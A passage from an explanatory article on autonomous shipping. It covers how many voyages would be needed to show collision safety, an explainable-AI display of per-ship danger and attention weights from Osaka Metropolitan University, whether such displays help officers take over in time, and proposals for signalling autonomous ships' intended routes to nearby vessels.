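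There have been far too few voyages for the kind of comparison that Waymo's mileage allows. Yara Birkeland made 175 voyages in roughly its first two years. Even if software had steered every one, it would have covered only about 1,900 nautical miles, which Waymo's cars cover in some 11 minutes at two million miles a week. Suppose crewed ships on such a route had one collision in 10,000 voyages. An autonomous ship would need about 30,000 voyages without a collision to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. At Yara Birkeland's two and a half voyages a week, that would take 230 years.

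A hundred similar ships could do it in a little over two years, but people need some evidence before they allow that many. Counting crew interventions would be more useful in the meantime, because they should happen much more often than collisions. The Nippon Foundation's two accounts describe the ships' equipment and routes but don't include the number of interventions or encounters. Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from the four ships and could check how often the crew overrode the software and whether it forced other vessels to change course.

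### Displaying the danger behind a turn

Officers might cope better with unusual manoeuvres if they could see why the system made them. *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Yoshioka and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a steering policy, built at Osaka Metropolitan University, that can display the danger it assigns to each nearby ship.

Their method trains two neural networks together, an actor that sets the rudder and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Their critic adds together a score for heading towards the destination and a separate score for each nearby ship, whereas a critic normally produces only a single total. A lower score means the critic rates that ship as more dangerous, so a screen can colour the ships by score.

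A dangerous ship may still have little influence on the current turn. The actor therefore gives each ship an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The display multiplies danger by attention. Suppose a crossing ship has a danger of 0.8 and a weight of 0.6, which gives 0.48. Once it has passed, a harmless ship might get a weight of 0.95, simply because the weights must still add up to 1. If its danger is 0.05, the display shows less than 0.05. (These numbers are invented, and treat danger as positive.)

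The attention weights have an advantage over the written reasons that Wagner and colleagues tested in cars, because the weights are part of the calculation that sets the rudder. But the danger scores come from the critic, which trains the actor and does not steer. The reward also has no term for which ship must give way, so the display can show which ship prompted a turn but not whether the turn follows the COLREGs.

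Yoshioka and Hashimoto tried another measure, which compares the predicted reward for the chosen rudder angle with that for going straight ahead. In one simulated encounter, the two measures showed similar trends at around 600 seconds but different ones between 200 and 500 seconds. An officer who saw both could have drawn different conclusions about the same manoeuvre. The researchers say they will need experts to evaluate the measures further.

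In MarineLink's *Explainable AI for Autonomous Ship Navigation Aims to Increase Trust* (2025), Hashimoto says he hopes such explanations will earn the trust of maritime workers. But trust helps only if officers trust the software less when it is wrong. Otherwise, an officer who finds the display convincing might take over too late. The Osaka tests used simulations without mariners, so they cannot show whether the display makes the ship more predictable or only increases trust in it.

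Researchers could test the display by pausing a simulator and asking officers, some with it and some without, to predict the next manoeuvre. The test should include encounters in which the software is about to make a mistake. If the display works, officers who have it should predict more accurately and take over sooner when necessary. If they only report more confidence, the display could be making the ship less safe.

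### Telling the other ships

The crew of a nearby fishing boat cannot see a display on an autonomous ship's bridge or in a control room. Porathe suggests marking ships in autonomous mode with a purple light and publishing a live chart of what their sensors have detected and where they intend to go. Ships could also send their next waypoints to others through AIS. In a 2014 simulator study, 11 professionals, including bridge officers and pilots, were positive overall about seeing other ships' intended routes. Their approval is a reason to pursue the idea, but it does not show that they anticipated manoeuvres any better.

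Porathe also wants the software to behave like a human officer, even when it can calculate further ahead. Turning hours early to avoid a future encounter might be sensible, but officers on nearby ships could easily misread the turn. Staying understandable could mean taking a less efficient route, which seems worthwhile while most ships have human crews.

Sharing a route helps only if the ship keeps to it. In the Lighthouse simulations, the software often replaced its route during an encounter. Nearby officers would have received a new plan each time, and small boats without AIS would not have received any of them.
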